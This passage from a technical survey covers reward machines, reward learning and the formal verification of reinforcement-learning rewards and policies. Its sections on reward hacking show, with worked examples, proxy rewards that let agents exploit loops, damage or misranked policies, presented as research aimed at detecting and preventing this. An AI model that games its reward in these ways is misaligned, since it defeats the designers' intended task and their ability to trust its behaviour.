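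1. The agent acts and records the probability of every proposition at each step.
2. From each recorded run, the algorithm samples ten possible sequences of definite labels. A proposition with probability 0.65 is true in about 65% of the samples.
3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a machine that fits the samples. It minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each sample that the machine gets wrong, so it can ignore unlikely samples instead of adding rules to explain them.
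4. The agent trains with this machine, using independent updating to track its state.
5. If the machine's predictions about how runs end are too often wrong, ILASP learns a new one.

The method assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode has ended in success or failure, for example because a person checks. Otherwise, there would be nothing reliable to test the machine against.

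An earlier version, which Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, stored its policies as tables and could handle only grids. The 2026 version uses neural policies and also works in a continuous environment, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, and its detections were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. (For the task with both coffee and mail, both of those sensors were noisy.)

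Results were good on short tasks. On the coffee task, agents with learned machines did as well as agents with a correct, handwritten one but took longer to train. An older method that treats all labels as true worked without noise but did much worse with it. On the longest of the main grid tasks, visiting four locations in order, Prob-IRM was reliable at 1 and 0.9, but one difficult set of maps lowered its performance at 0.8.

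With a detection accuracy of 0.8, performance began to fall for sequences of four locations and collapsed at five. The learner needs some successful runs in which every label is correct, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each location requires one correct detection, the chance of a correct sequence is 0.8³ ≈ 51% for three locations and 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% for five, and false detections along the way reduce it further.

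Two further tests show that performance depends heavily on the labels even when the machine is correct. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were noisy, agents with the handwritten machine did worse than agents with a learned one. Each step slightly raised the belief that the task was complete, so episodes ended early. This false belief happened to build up more slowly with the learned machine. A correct translation of the task is therefore not always the best one to use when sensors are unreliable.

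In the other test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured each classifier by its F1 score, which combines false and missed detections and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations, the label on which the safety rule depends. Neither the learned nor the handwritten machine led to optimal performance.

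### Learning the labels from the rewards

A neural reward machine needs no labelled data. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) starts from a known reward machine and a classifier with random weights. The reward machine specifies, for example, that the agent has to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, but not what they look like.

For each observation, the classifier gives a probability pᵢ for each symbol i. If the row vector q holds the current probabilities of the machine's states and Mᵢ is the transition matrix for symbol i, the next state probabilities are

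q′ = Σᵢ pᵢ q Mᵢ.

Multiplying q′ by a table of rewards gives a probability for each possible reward. All of these operations are differentiable, so the algorithm can adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the error between the predicted rewards and those the agent received. It does this at regular intervals while the agent learns its policy. The agent uses q′ as its memory of the task.

The rewards have to be informative. If the agent receives a reward only when it has visited all three places, the classifier learns nothing from an unsuccessful episode and learns from a successful one only that the last observation was of one of the three places, not which one. Umili and colleagues therefore use shaped rewards that depend on how many places are left to visit.

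The experiments used grids where the agent observed either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. The method performed much better than a recurrent network that had no knowledge of the task, and almost as well as a reward machine with the true labels, especially when the agent observed coordinates. However, it still needs a source of correct rewards, and shaped rewards require that source to detect partial progress. The true labelling function is this source in a simulator, but elsewhere a person or another sensor would have to provide the rewards.

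### Reasoning shortcuts

The learning curves show that the agent collects reward, but not that the classifier's "lava" means lava. Suppose an office robot learns its labels in this way from a task that requires both coffee and mail:

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ F(mail ∧ F office).

The classifier has swapped two labels, so it reports "mail" at the coffee machine and "coffee" in the mail room. If the robot goes to the mail room, the coffee machine and then the office, the classifier reports "coffee", "mail" and "office", in that order.

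| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | {mail} | {coffee} | {office} | true |
| Classifier's labels | {coffee} | {mail} | {office} | true |

Swapping the two words in the formula only exchanges its two halves, so the formula has the same truth value under both labellings in every run. Experience with this task therefore cannot reveal the mistake. But if the next task is to bring only coffee, the robot brings mail. If a designer adds a shield for the rule G ¬mail, the shield keeps the robot away from the coffee machine and lets it into the mail room. Checking the shield against the classifier's labels would reveal no violation.

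*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a classifier that fits the training data as well as possible although its concepts do not match the true ones. In the paper's main example, a car has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time. But an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency would drive into pedestrians if it used the same network.

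They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of facts in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns facts into an answer. A mapping α fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data.

Suppose the car should stop exactly when the light is red or there is a pedestrian. There are four kinds of scene: neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. To always choose the right action, the network has to label "neither" correctly, because no other label leads to "go". It can give each of the other three scenes any of their three labels, because all three lead to "stop". That allows 3³ = 27 mappings from scenes to labels, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

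This count assumes that the network treats all scenes of the same kind alike. A network that mixes several of these mappings at random can fit the data equally well, so if two mappings fit, infinitely many mixtures of them do too.

Umili and colleagues apply the same idea to temporal tasks by counting the ways of renaming symbols that leave the machine's output unchanged for every possible sequence. Even complete data could not rule out these renamings. In the task with the pickaxe, lava and door, the environment also contains a gem and empty cells. The three required places can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cells don't affect the task, so each can have either of their two names, giving 2² = 4 ways. Together these make 6 × 4 = 24 combinations, of which 23 are wrong.

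For tasks that only require the agent to visit places, an average of 27.3 of the 3,125 possible renamings fitted, including the correct one. For tasks that also forbid certain places, the average was 6. More detailed specifications rule out more shortcuts, but not necessarily all.

### Remedies and their cost in labels

The remedies that Marconato and colleagues analyse all add conditions on α. In the example of the car, the count changes as follows.

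| Information available in training | Mappings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions for the car | 27 | 26 |
| The same, and the scene must be recoverable from the concepts | 6 | 5 |
| The same decisions, and correct decisions for the ambulance | 4 | 3 |
| The car's decisions, and labels for red lights | 4 | 3 |
| Decisions for both vehicles, and labels for red lights | 1 | 0 |

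Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network has to rebuild the input from the concepts, which prevents two different kinds of scene from having the same description. It does not prevent any swap of concepts, including the one between pedestrians and red lights. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and direct labelling.

Training on several tasks requires correct answers for each task but no labels for individual facts. The ambulance's decisions show whether there is a pedestrian, which eliminates the dangerous swap. The three remaining shortcuts concern only whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present. To remove them, someone has to label the light, but only in scenes with pedestrians. Labelling a few facts can therefore remove as many shortcuts as labelling all of them, if the designer knows which facts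 are still ambiguous.

For the office robot, a separate coffee task would distinguish coffee from mail. A few labelled pictures of the coffee machine and the mail room would also work if the network recognises both places reliably from every angle.

In their experiments, Marconato and colleagues found that shortcuts occur even with large, unbiased datasets, and that no remedy works in all cases. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a more recent overview, argues that awareness of shortcuts helps mitigate them, but also presents an impossibility result on bounding their risk.

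Checking the finished system also requires labels. Suppose a designer takes 59 complete runs of the trained policy, has people label every step, and finds that the classifier made no mistakes. If 5% or more of all runs contained an error, the probability of this result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain a wrong label. With 200 steps per run, this takes 11,800 labelled steps. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299 runs and 59,800 steps. This confidence applies only to the policy and environment that produced the runs, so people have to label a new set if the robot continues to learn or the decorations move.

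## Constraints on learned reward functions

When designers cannot write down a rule, an algorithm can infer it from examples, such as runs judged by a person, expert demonstrations, or preferences between pairs of runs. The inferred reward usually fits the examples but may still reward the wrong behaviour in situations they do not cover.

### Learning from labelled runs

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, divide recorded runs into goal traces, which end in success, dead-end traces, which end in failure, and incomplete traces. A learner typically looks for the smallest reward machine that accepts every goal trace, rejects every dead-end trace, and does neither with the incomplete ones. For example, the office robot may have made three runs:

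| Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|
| {coffee}, {}, {office} | goal |
| {office}, {} | incomplete |
| {coffee}, {decoration} | dead end |

A machine with one ordinary state cannot fit these runs, because it would have to accept at {office} in the first run but not in the second. The handwritten machine, which has two ordinary states, fits all three. A machine that ignores decorations until the robot has coffee also fits them, since no run includes a breakage before that point. It has one rule fewer than the handwritten machine, so a learner biased toward short descriptions will choose it.

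Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that methods for finding the smallest reward machine scale poorly with the number of states. They first learn machines for simple tasks, such as making paper and leather in a crafting game, and then let the machine for making a book call them. This worked for some tasks where learning a single large machine did not. The more recent *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares inference methods on grids of 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells, with tasks of three to five phases.

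Noisy rewards are a separate problem from the noisy labels that Parac and colleagues deal with. If the same sequence of labels earns 0.9 in one run and 1.1 in another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that even without such contradictions, the learned machine tends to become impractically large because it fits the noise. The simplest remedy is to repeat each run several times and average the rewards, but this works only if the agent can repeat a run on demand.

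### Questions that separate the candidates

A person could settle the question about decorations by judging a single run, {decoration}, {coffee}, {office}. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) generates such questions automatically for LTLf formulas. Its algorithm lists all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the person's answers so far. It picks one as its hypothesis and another as an alternative, then searches for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. The person only has to say whether this run is acceptable, and either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the algorithm drops the alternative without asking.

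In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

At one point, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only some delivery after each pickup. The algorithm presents the run {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which satisfies this formula, but the person rejects it because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. The algorithm finds the right formula after 20 questions, or 16 if the person also hints that a delivery must follow each pickup.

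Roy and Huang tested the algorithm on 36 formulas, and it identified all of them when it compared the hypothesis with every rival. When it could query any sequence of labels, it needed an average of 16.2 queries, ten of which were on an initial random sample. For the largest formulas, it needed about 21 queries and generated up to 5.1 million candidates. This is efficient, since reducing 5.1 million candidates to one would take 23 queries even if every answer halved the number left.

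One variant stops if none of three chosen rival formulas leads to a question. It needed slightly fewer questions but often returned the wrong formula. In simulated environments such as the office grid, 60 random test runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 runs exposed 21. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2% of random runs. But an agent trained on a wrong formula does not act at random, and each of its runs may reach a situation where the two formulas differ.

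In these experiments, a program that never made a mistake stood in for the person, and the algorithm was given the size of the correct formula to within one symbol. Wrong hints were harmless when they only changed the order of the comparisons, but when the algorithm used wrong hints to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

The result can also depend on the environment in which the questions arise. In a taxi simulation, "eventually drop off the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then drop them off" are equivalent because every passenger starts outside the taxi. The algorithm may return either formula, but the two would differ if a passenger started on board.

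### Learning from an expert's behaviour

An expert's behaviour also gives information about the task. If the office robot goes left from cell (4, 6) after one history and down after another, the two histories must have led to different machine states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, collect many such pairs and use a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints, to search for a machine and a labelling function together. The solver has no access to labels or rewards.

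In one task, a robot on a 4 × 4 grid repeatedly carries goods from one place to another while avoiding a danger zone. After histories of up to three steps, more than 150,000 candidates remained, and the researchers kept 10,000. Their algorithm then queried the expert's policy on pairs of histories that lead to the same machine state in about half of a sample of candidates and to different states in the rest. With a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials had narrowed the set to 12 solutions by the time histories reached 12 steps. Randomly chosen queries had made no progress even at 20 steps.

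The 12 solutions differ only in the names of their states and symbols. The names don't affect the task, but as with the swapped coffee and mail labels, a person has to find out which symbol stands for the danger zone before adding a rule about it. The method also assumes that the expert is optimal in a specific sense and that the algorithm can find the exact probability of each of the expert's actions after any history. The numerical rewards require a separate step.

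### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, but a reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. The maximum-entropy method avoids this problem by assuming that the probability of a run increases exponentially with its total reward. A reward of 0 would then make all runs equally likely, which is a bad explanation for an expert who always delivers the coffee. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first learned an automaton from labelled demonstrations and then fitted its rewards with the maximum-entropy method. Their approach learned four delivery and patrol tasks in the office grid on which two older methods without an automaton failed.

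Potential-based shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so an expert's choices cannot reveal whether the reward includes it. Demonstrations may also leave important reward values undetermined. For example, an expert might always take a ten-step detour to the office instead of a four-step route across a decoration. The reward is 1 for delivery and −c for breaking the decoration on the second step, and γ = 0.9. The detour has a return of 0.387 and the short route 0.729 − 0.9c, so the expert's choice is optimal for any c greater than 0.38.

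Penalties of 0.5 and 500 therefore explain the behaviour equally well. But if building work lengthens the detour to 30 steps, the detour's return falls to 0.047. A robot with a penalty of 0.5 will cross the decoration, for a return of 0.279, while one with a penalty of 500 will still take the detour.

Constraint inference assumes the task reward is known and uses demonstrations to infer only what is forbidden. The expert gives up a return of 0.342 by taking the detour, which suggests that something on the short route is forbidden. But if the short route crosses three cells that the detour avoids, the demonstration does not show which of them is forbidden. It also does not show whether cells the expert had no reason to enter are forbidden, or whether the expert was avoiding a strict prohibition or a large penalty.

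### Certifying an agent's reward with questions

It can be easier to check whether an agent's reward is acceptable than to infer it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define an agent as aligned with a person if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of k features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In the office, the features could be deliveries and breakages, with weights w₁ and w₂. If the agent prefers run B to run A, its weights satisfy

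w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0,

where Φ is the discounted total of each feature over the run. The detour has totals of (0.387, 0) and the short route (0.729, 0.9). An agent that prefers the detour therefore has weights with −0.342w₁ − 0.9w₂ > 0. With w₁ = 1, this means w₂ < −0.38, the same threshold as before.

The full test has an inequality for every state and every pair of a best and a worse action, though many of these are redundant. If the agent's weights satisfy all of them, every policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the person. A reward of 0 for everything fails because the inequalities are strict. Brown and colleagues prove that any of four kinds of query is sufficient:

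| What the tester can ask for | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| The reward weights | 1 |
| The reward of individual states | at most k |
| The best achievable return from states and actions | at most k(m + 1), where m is the largest number of possible next states |
| Preferences between runs | depends on the task |

In a small grid with a goal, ordinary cells and water, two preference questions were enough. The first checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary cells, and the second checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

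The proof assumes that the agent maximises its reward exactly, that its answers reflect this reward, and that its reward uses the same features as the person's. The features can come from a neural network, but a neural policy is rarely exactly optimal. Asking the agent which action it would take cannot prove exact alignment, because a policy that chooses actions at random may act differently the next time.

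The certificate also applies only to the environment used to compute the inequalities. The agent with a breakage penalty of 0.5 passes the test for the ten-step detour, but with a 30-step detour the penalty would have to exceed 0.76. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can cover all environments with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build two special environments and obtain the agent's entire optimal policy in each. In a driving simulation, the best tests were 100% accurate when a program replaced the person. Accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real human preferences.

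### Hackable pairs of rewards

Value alignment verification deals with optimal policies, but training passes through many others and usually stops before it reaches an optimal one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare how two reward functions rank all policies in a given set. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, the pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

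J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy, the reward that the robot receives, counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair is unhackable, because omitting the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. But the robot could also clean rooms with some probability:

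| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now ranks these policies the wrong way round, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. A pair is unhackable only if the two rewards are equivalent (they rank all policies identically) or at least one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). The result covers ordinary reward functions in finite environments, so it also applies to a reward machine once the machine's state is part of the environment's state.

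The proof relies on the fact that a return is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. R₁ and R₂ can be seen as arrows in the space of these visit counts, considering only directions in which the counts can change. If there is an angle θ > 0 between the arrows, a small step in the direction R₁/|R₁| − R₂/|R₂| changes J₁ in proportion to |R₁|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and J₂ in proportion to −|R₂|(1 − cos θ), which is negative. Starting from a policy that takes every action with positive probability, a small enough step always leads to another valid policy. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the arrows point in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent.

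The theorem still holds for only those policies whose return is within any fixed ε > 0 of the optimum, and for only nearly deterministic policies.

For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always a non-trivial reward that is neither equivalent to the true one nor hackable with respect to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original statement. With only two policies, for example, the condition fails, and any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either the same way or in opposite ways.

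### What this means for checking a proxy

A proxy reward that is unhackable over all stochastic policies must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and is hardly simpler than the true reward. For a short list of policies, a designer can estimate each policy's return under both rewards and compare the rankings. The result does not extend to policies outside the list, and listing every policy is infeasible even for the office robot, which has 4⁴³² ≈ 10²⁶⁰ deterministic policies on its 432 product states. A simulator with the wrong dynamics can also reverse the ranking, even when the reward is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that in this case, restricting the policies to a finite set does not in general guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

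Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. They call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never produce the policies that make it so.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same objection and proposes a weaker definition. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies are not hackable in this sense. A policy that maximises a corrected proxy is therefore no worse than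 the reference policy, but it may still be far from the best.

### Checking a condition on a reward network

Designers can also check a single condition on the reward function. Consider a small neural network that calculates the reward from goal achievement g and damage d, both between 0 and 1:

r(g, d) = 3 · max(0, g − 0.5d) + max(0, d − 0.8).

Each "max" is a standard neural unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The condition is that more damage never raises the reward. It holds on successful episodes, where g = 1 and the reward falls from 3 with no damage to 1.8 at d = 0.8 and 1.7 at d = 1. On episodes where the robot achieves nothing, g = 0 and the first unit outputs 0. The reward is then 0 up to d = 0.8 but rises to 0.2 at d = 1, which violates the condition.

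The condition holds for every g of at least 0.5, so tests on successful episodes never find the fault, however many are run. But a robot at the start of its training achieves nothing, so it can earn more by wrecking the office than by standing still. Once it causes maximum damage, it also receives no additional reward for progress until g exceeds 0.5.

Bound propagation finds the fault by calculating the range of each unit's input over a whole region at once. An active first unit contributes −1.5 to the slope of r with respect to d, and an active second unit contributes 1. Over all possible inputs, either unit may be active or inactive, so the slope lies between −1.5 and 1, which is inconclusive. The program then divides the inputs into smaller regions:

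| g | d | Range of g − 0.5d | Range of d − 0.8 | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 1 | −0.8 to 0 | −1.5 to 0 | condition holds |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.5 | condition holds |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.5 to 1 | divide further |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | condition fails |

An SMT solver instead searches for a counterexample, which consists of values g, d and d′ with d < d′ and r(g, d′) > r(g, d). Each of the two units can be active or inactive at each of the two levels of damage, which gives 16 cases. Each case is a set of linear inequalities. One counterexample is g = 0, d = 0.8 and d′ = 1. If the designer adds the requirement g = 1, none of the 16 cases has a solution, which proves that the condition holds for successful episodes.

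Every additional unit multiplies the number of cases by four, so solvers for large networks must rule out most cases without checking each one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking this kind of condition, called monotonicity, is exactly as hard as certifying robustness (proving that small changes to the input do not change the result). The same solvers therefore work for both. The problem is harder for networks with smooth sigmoid units, and existing monotonicity checkers either exclude such networks or cannot settle every case.

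A network that passes may still reward damage indirectly, because the condition compares only episodes with the same g. In the example, achieving the whole goal with maximum damage earns 1.7, more than the 1.5 for achieving half of it with no damage.

Little published work seems to apply neural network verifiers to learned reward models, although the tools are developed enough to have a regular competition, with 2024 results reported in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). In other formal work on learned rewards, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses Lean to certify that learned preferences are complete and transitive, meaning that they rank any two outcomes and contain no cycles. But any model that ranks outcomes by a single number, even one that rewards damage, has both properties.

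Designers can also build monotonicity into a network. In the example, damage affects the reward along two paths. The product of the weights is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 along one and 1 × 1 = 1 along the other. If training allows only paths whose product is at most 0, more damage can never raise the reward, and no solver is needed. Researchers have developed monotonic networks for other purposes, and *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains a related type specifically for verification.

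All these methods need damage to be an explicit input. A reward model that receives camera images or text has no such input, so designers first need a network that estimates damage, and the proof then applies to the estimate rather than to the actual damage.

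## Methods of verification and what each one proves

The condition on damage in the previous section applies to each reward separately. But an agent maximises the return, and rewards that look reasonable individually can add up to the wrong behaviour. Designers can search the reward for such faults before training, check the policy after training, run proofs during training, or test the finished agent.

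### Loops that pay better than the task

Suppose a robot earns 1 each time it picks up a parcel and 10 for delivering it ten steps later, which ends the episode. The robot can also drop the parcel and pick it up again. With γ = 0.95, the two plans have these returns:

- pick up and deliver: 1 + 10 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.0
- pick up every second step forever: 1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

The best policy therefore never delivers anything. No discount factor changes this, because delivery beats the loop only if 10γ⁸(1 − γ²) > 1, and the left side never exceeds 0.82.

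A program can find this fault without training an agent. It combines the reward machine with a coarse model of the environment, which lists what the robot can do and how many steps each thing takes. The result here is a graph with three nodes: next to the parcel, holding it, and delivered. The program removes the delivery transition, computes the highest return available in the rest of the graph, and compares it with the highest return of a plan that delivers. If the first number is higher, the robot profits from avoiding its task. (Searching for any loop with a positive total would be too strict, because a patrol robot is supposed to go in a loop.)

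The designer can then raise the delivery reward above 15.5, or pay for the pickup through potential-based shaping, under which the loop earns nothing.

The answer depends on the coarse model. If each pickup and drop took four steps instead of two, the loop would be worth only 5.4, so the check can miss a loop if the model overstates its length. If the model omits dropping, the loop does not appear at all. The language model in the key-and-door task of Creus Castanver and colleagues made this mistake when it left the same transition out of its reward machine. The answer also depends on when the episode ends. If the robot could pick up another parcel ten steps after each delivery, repeated deliveries would be worth 10.9, slightly more than the loop.

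### An early attempt to verify rewards

In 2018, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, in *MOVEMO*, applied a model checker to a reward function for a simulated racing car. Each of the car's goals, such as staying in the middle of the road or driving at 100 km/h on straight stretches, has its own automaton, which gives a reward in each state. The whole model has six automata with 21 states. The model checker, UPPAAL, then tests conditions such as

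AG(on a straight ∧ more than 10 km/h too slow → speed reward < 0),

where AG means "in every state of every possible run". It covers all combinations of sensor values, which the researchers first rounded to a finite set. If a condition fails, UPPAAL produces a counterexample. Once all conditions hold, another tool, LARVA, turns the automata into a monitor that gives the agent its rewards during training.

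The researchers report that verification helped them fix mistakes in their rewards. Without other cars on the track, agents trained with the verified reward needed an average of 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 303 for an existing reward function. They also spent more time in the middle of the road (84% against 61%). With other cars, they again learned in fewer episodes but were stuck more often (37% of the time against 30%). The two reward functions differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much the verification contributed.

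One of the published conditions also looks faulty. It states that the total reward is positive when the car is in the middle of the road, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. But the formula also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h below the target, which seems to contradict this. If the researchers checked the condition in that form, it would be true whatever the rewards were.

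Conditions of this kind would not reveal the parcel loop, because a pickup and a delivery are both good events with positive rewards, so every state passes. The fault is in the sum of the rewards over time, which Mallozzi and colleagues did not check.

### Probabilistic model checking of a policy

With a fixed policy, the product of environment and automaton has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, a process in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. Let x(z) be the probability that a run from product state z satisfies the specification. Then x(z) is 1 where the specification is already certain to hold, 0 where it can no longer hold, and otherwise

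x(z) = Σ p′(z′ | z, π(z)) · x(z′),

where the sum is over all next states z′. A model checker solves these equations for all states together.

For example, suppose the office robot has its coffee and stands next to both the office and a decoration. The action its policy chooses moves it into the office with probability 0.8, leaves it in place with probability 0.1, and makes it slip onto the decoration with probability 0.1. The probability x that it reaches the office without stepping on the decoration satisfies x = 0.8 + 0.1x, so x = 8/9 ≈ 0.889, which a simulation would only estimate.

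The policy can be a neural network of any design, because the model checker uses only the action it chooses in each state. COOL-MC, a tool that connects policies to the model checker Storm, starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the possible next states, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on the number of reachable states.

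Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this method on environments with up to 16,496 states and networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The policies were unusual in that language models wrote the weights directly, without training. In one task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

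¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U (two jobs done).

One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but satisfied this requirement with probability 1. After the language model revised the weights to match more of the optimal actions, the share rose to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell to 0. The percentage counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, so it can be high even when a single wrong action on the taxi's actual route makes it fail every time. A single test run would also have exposed this failure, so exact calculation is more useful when failures are rare.

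A result for one task may not carry over to a slightly longer one. Gross obtained six networks for two jobs without the fuel rule, and all six completed both jobs with probability 1. When he checked them on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two never completed the third job.

Probabilistic model checking needs the probability of every transition, although *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes support for models in which each probability is known only to lie in some interval. The number of states is harder to deal with, because it multiplies with every new variable. The office robot has at most 432 product states. Adding ten doors that can be open or closed raises the maximum to 432 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 442,000, and 20 doors raise it to about 453 million. Complicated formulas add to the problem because their automata can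 be exponentially large.

Language models can also serve as policies. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state in words, asked a model for an action and passed the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always got the same answer, and the models had no memory of earlier steps. The largest chain had 691 states and took 11 minutes. A small reasoning model needed over four hours for 17 states in one environment and exceeded the five-hour limit in another, because it generates a lot of text before each action.

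On a frozen lake with holes, four of the five language models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it could reach only four of the 16 cells, so it could not get to the goal in the opposite corner.

### Verifying the network on a region of inputs

A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so a model checker cannot visit them one by one. A neural network verifier instead examines the network on a whole region of inputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right. The region contains all distance readings the robot could get, allowing for sensor noise, when an obstacle is directly ahead. The property to verify is that the network never chooses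 "forward" in this region.

The methods are the ones used to check reward networks. If bound propagation shows that the score for "forward" lies between −1 and 0.5 everywhere in the region, and the score for "left" is at least 0.7, the network never selects "forward" there.

The verifier needs only the network and the region, not a model of the environment. But as with reward networks, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition for these tools, which had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Marzari and colleagues class several tools as ready for fully connected or convolutional policy networks. They also list a tool for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but do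 not class it as ready.

Some methods measure how common violations are instead of ruling them out. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi (2023) developed ProVe, a tool for robot policies that estimates the probability that a network violates a requirement. More recent methods bound this probability without assuming a particular kind of sensor noise. These estimates and bounds apply to inputs from a chosen region, and the robot may encounter those inputs more or less often in practice.

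All these results apply only to single decisions. A robot that never chooses "forward" within 20 cm of an obstacle can still hit it if it arrives too fast to stop. To cover whole runs, a verifier can start with the set of possible initial states, calculate a set that contains all possible next states, and repeat this for every step. Each calculation overestimates the set a little, and the errors compound. If each step widens the set by an extra 10%, the set is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps and will probably include a collision that could never happen.

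### Certificates

A certificate is a function V that gives each state a number, and it lets us prove something about infinitely many steps by checking only individual steps. If V is never negative, and every possible step outside the target area lowers it by at least some fixed ε > 0, the agent must reach the target area, because otherwise V would eventually become negative. Control theorists call such functions Lyapunov functions.

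Suppose a robot has to return to its charging station. Its policy changes its position x relative to the station, in metres, to

x′ = 0.8x + w,

where w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Take V(x) = |x|. At a distance of 1 metre or more, V falls by at least 0.2|x| − 0.1 ≥ 0.1 on every step. A robot that starts 5 metres away therefore gets within 1 metre in at most 41 steps. (The true worst case is ten steps, so the certificate is correct but crude.) Once it is within 1 metre, its next distance is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 metres, so it stays there forever.

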